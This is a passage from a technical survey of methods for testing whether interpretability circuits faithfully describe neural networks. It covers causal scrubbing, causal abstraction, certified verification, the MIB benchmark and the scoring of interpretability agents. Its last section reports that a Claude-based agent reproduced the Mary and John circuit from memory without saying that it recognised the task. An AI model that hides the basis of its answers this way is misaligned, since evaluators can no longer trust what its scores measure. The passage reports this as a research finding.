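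- Independence: after the experimenter removes the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be statistically independent of the intact model's. This is stricter than asking for an average of zero, because the remainder could average zero and still do better on the prompts where the model does well.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its edges. A circuit edge should have a larger effect than at least 90% of these.

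They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier work. Two came from Tracr, two from GPT-2 small, and the other two, the induction and docstring circuits, from small transformers. The induction circuit completes a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a piece of Python documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
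| Proportion of "x" (Tracr) | pass | pass | pass |
| Reversing a list (Tracr) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary and John | fail | fail | fail |
| Completing a range of years | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small fail every test, but both were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model. About 20% of the edges in the Mary and John circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for years, could be removed without much effect on faithfulness.

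The equivalence test counts how often a circuit scores higher than the model, but ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 above the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest would pass. A pass therefore rules out a consistent error in one direction but not large errors on individual prompts. For equivalence and independence, a pass means only that the data didn't reveal a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real differences.

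Redundancy makes minimality conflict with independence, just as it does with knockout completeness. If either of two parallel paths is enough on its own, a circuit with both fails minimality and a circuit with only one fails independence, so a better search can't always find a circuit that passes both tests.

Shi and colleagues also found that, in both GPT-2 small tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the removed activations were replaced with ones from prompts with key words changed. This didn't happen with zero ablation. They conclude that the size of the damage isn't enough to judge a circuit, which counts against relying on removal completeness alone.

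### Causal scrubbing

A circuit could pass all of these tests even if the account of what its parts do is wrong, because the tests never use that account. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a test that does. The experimenter states what each part represents, then makes every replacement that should be harmless if this is true. For example, the hypothesis might be that head D detects which of the two names repeats, first or second, that head A uses this to copy the other name, and that nothing else matters.

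1. Choose a reference prompt, such as the usual one, where the answer is "Mary".
2. Start at the output. Only A should matter here, so give all the output's other inputs their activations from one random prompt.
3. A's output should represent the answer, so take it from another prompt with the same answer, such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to".
4. Go back a step. D's signal to A should represent only that the second name repeats, so take it from a third prompt where this is true, such as one where Alice and Bob go out and Bob gives something away. A still needs the names "Mary" and "Tom", but its remaining inputs come from another random prompt.
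5. Continue back to the input, let the network finish, and repeat with many reference prompts. If the hypothesis is right, the average score should be the same as without the replacements.

Unlike ordinary ablation, this test also replaces the circuit's own activations. If a hypothesis passes, the behaviour on the tested prompts doesn't depend heavily on information the hypothesis leaves out. The test is demanding because it makes the replacements together. For a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, testing the largest hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 inputs.

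Redwood Research measured how much of each model's performance survived the test. For the parenthesis model, two versions of the hypothesis that each left some steps unspecified recovered 88% and 84%, while a version that specified every step recovered 72%. For induction in a two-layer language model, the standard account recovered only 35%, although the heads involved were already well known. Revising the account to let the heads match three consecutive tokens, and to include some other routes for information, raised this to 86%.

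However, a false or incomplete hypothesis can still pass.

- If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't tell which one the model uses. On Wang and colleagues' original sentences, for example, a hypothesis about grammar would do as well as one about repetition.
- Leaving out parts that work against the answer can raise the score. The negative name movers are Redwood Research's own example. Taking their activations from random prompts stops them from lowering the score of "Mary", and the gain can hide the loss from some other omission.
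- Independent replacements can remove harmful noise. If two noise terms each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, their sum has a variance of 3. Taking them from separate prompts reduces it to 2, so the model may do better than it should.

The test also needs prompts that match exactly on each feature, which may not exist in the data, and it can be slow because it visits each component once for every path from that component to the output. Redwood Research suggest adding an adversary, who can make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most. If someone has left out the negative heads, the adversary can add them and show that the score was inflated.

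It's also hard to know whether a score of 72% describes an explanation that is nearly right or one too incomplete to be useful. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, later commented that he had been wrong to think he understood these numbers. In a further comment, he said that the results had helped persuade the group to stop working on interpretability, and that he didn't think anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. According to another comment, explanations of how small networks do modular arithmetic held up well.

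### Causal abstraction

The general theory behind these swaps is causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) divides the step from network to algorithm into three operations. For the Mary and John task, these would be dropping variables, such as activations that don't affect the choice of name; merging variables, so that hundreds of neurons become one variable that records which name repeats; and merging values, so that many activation patterns count as "the second name". Geiger (2025) uses the same theory to describe patching, causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders in common terms.

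Researchers test an abstraction by making the same swap in the algorithm and in the network and comparing the results, as in distributed alignment search. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the output unchanged, and it never compares the network's output with the algorithm's, as a comment on Redwood Research's post points out. A test that includes swaps meant to change the output can therefore catch an algorithm that groups the prompts correctly but predicts the wrong effect.

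For an exact abstraction, the algorithm and the network must agree under every swap that the alignment allows. Large language models don't meet this standard, so according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers aim for an approximate abstraction and report the proportion of swaps that agree. Readers can't tell from that proportion whether the failures are scattered or all come from one kind of prompt that the algorithm gets wrong. A perfect score doesn't rule out other algorithms either, since Méloux and colleagues found networks that matched several perfectly.

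### Certified tests

Every test so far uses a finite sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit stays faithful for every input in a continuous range, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. They join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one large network with a shared input. They then use verification software to try to prove that no input in the range can make the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance.

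They compared a greedy search that checked faithfulness on sampled inputs before removing each part with one that required proof of faithfulness. For handwritten digits, the parts were neurons, and for the other images they were convolutional filters, which detect local patterns.

| Images | Sampled circuits faithful throughout the range | Average time, sampled | Average time, certified | Average size, sampled and certified |
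|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 and 19.2 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 and 29.6 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 and 15.8 |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 and 6.8 |

The certified circuits were faithful throughout the range in 100% of cases because the search removes a part only after proving that removing it is safe. The failure rate of sampling is more informative, as is the small number of extra parts needed to fix those failures. A typical certified circuit for digits had about three more neurons than a sampled one.

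Hadad and colleagues ran a similar comparison for their requirement that a circuit stay faithful when the ablated parts are set to any values they take over a range of inputs. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation met it in only 33% to 63% of cases. Certified circuits again met it in every case and were about the same size, but took 3 to 90 minutes to find.

A certificate rules out every counterexample within its range, which no amount of sampling can do. But it covers only small neighbourhoods around chosen images, and it doesn't establish what any part represents. The networks are also very small by current standards, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification software can't yet handle the most advanced models.

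### Checks against known answers

Researchers can also check a test on a network whose mechanism they already know. Both Tracr circuits pass all three of Shi and colleagues' tests, which is some evidence that the failures in GPT-2 small come from the circuits rather than the tests. Makou and colleagues also checked their transfer test this way, using transformers trained to follow two rules. Direct ablations had already confirmed in six of these transformers that the two rules relied on different components.

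These checks cover only the problems that the known networks have. The Tracr model for proportions has two layers with one head each, and there is no reason to expect a compiled program to contain backups or heads that work against the answer. A test that works on this model could still fail on a trained language model.

*MIB* (2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods on ordinary language models. One track is for finding circuits and the other for finding where a model stores a given variable. The circuit track has two metrics that don't require a known answer:

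$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a proportion $k$ of the edges, and $F$ is its faithfulness. Averaging over sizes in this way means that nobody has to pick a cutoff. Higher is better for CPR (circuit performance ratio), and 0 is best for CMD (circuit–model distance).

Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 at half the sizes and 1.5 at the other half. Its CPR is 1, the same as if its circuits matched the model at every size, but its CMD is 0.5 instead of 0. CPR also rises when a method leaves out parts that lower the model's score, such as negative name movers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) therefore recommends CPR for finding the parts that help a model do well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including undesirable behaviour.

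CMD suits completeness better, but it still measures faithfulness, so a method could get the best score on the benchmark while missing every backup component.

In the original results, gradient-based attribution methods and mask-learning methods found the best circuits. For locating variables, supervised methods did best, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than the plain coordinates of the activation vector. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported results for RelP, an attribution method that changes how gradients pass back through the network. On Llama 3.1, RelP had the best CMD on three of the five tasks and the second best on the other two.

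A high ranking on the benchmark may not carry over to other tasks. Makou and colleagues note that EAP-IG, the gradient method that did much worse than ACDC on their copying task, performed best on average in the original *MIB* comparison.

### Scoring AI agents that explain circuits

Published circuits now also serve as answer keys for testing AI agents that do interpretability research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent from Claude Opus 4.1. The agent received the components of a known circuit and 20 prompts, ran its own experiments on each component, and described what the component did. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 judged which published description each answer matched.

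Across six published circuits, the agent came reasonably close to the human explanations. But it did no better overall than a simpler system in which Claude read a fixed set of results and answered once. Haklay and colleagues then examined what the scores meant and found several problems.

The answer key can be wrong or incomplete, so an agent can lose marks for a correct description. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. On 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases.

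The model may also have memorised the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. It got all the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads right, but added two wrong heads to the duplicate token class. During the analysis it never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms, so a reader could easily have missed that it had memorised the circuit. For a less familiar circuit, it could guess much of the algorithm from the task alone.

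Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its experiments at all by mixing increasing amounts of noise into the results. The agent's accuracy on the Mary and John task fell sharply once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory can't account for the whole score. At lower noise levels the score barely changed, which could reflect either memory or an ability to interpret noisy results.

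The agent's score can't show whether it would have noticed a missing component, because it received the list of components. The list for GPT-2 small had 18 heads in six groups, which is the size of Wang and colleagues' circuit without its eight backup heads.

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that doesn't need an answer key. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output, so they measured the effect of exchanging every pair. They then scored each grouping by how much more interchangeable heads were within groups than between them, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small, random groups scored −0.28, the published groups 0.21, and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. The score measures only whether similar heads are grouped together, so a grouping can score well even if the descriptions of its groups are wrong.

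Researchers can also score explanations by what they predict. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and edits the prompts to learn what caused it. By this measure, an explanation is good if it helps someone predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading a model's activations predicted the results no better than agents that had only read the transcript. The method tests whether information about a model's internals adds to what a reader could work out without it, but it doesn't test circuits, because the edits change prompts and not components.
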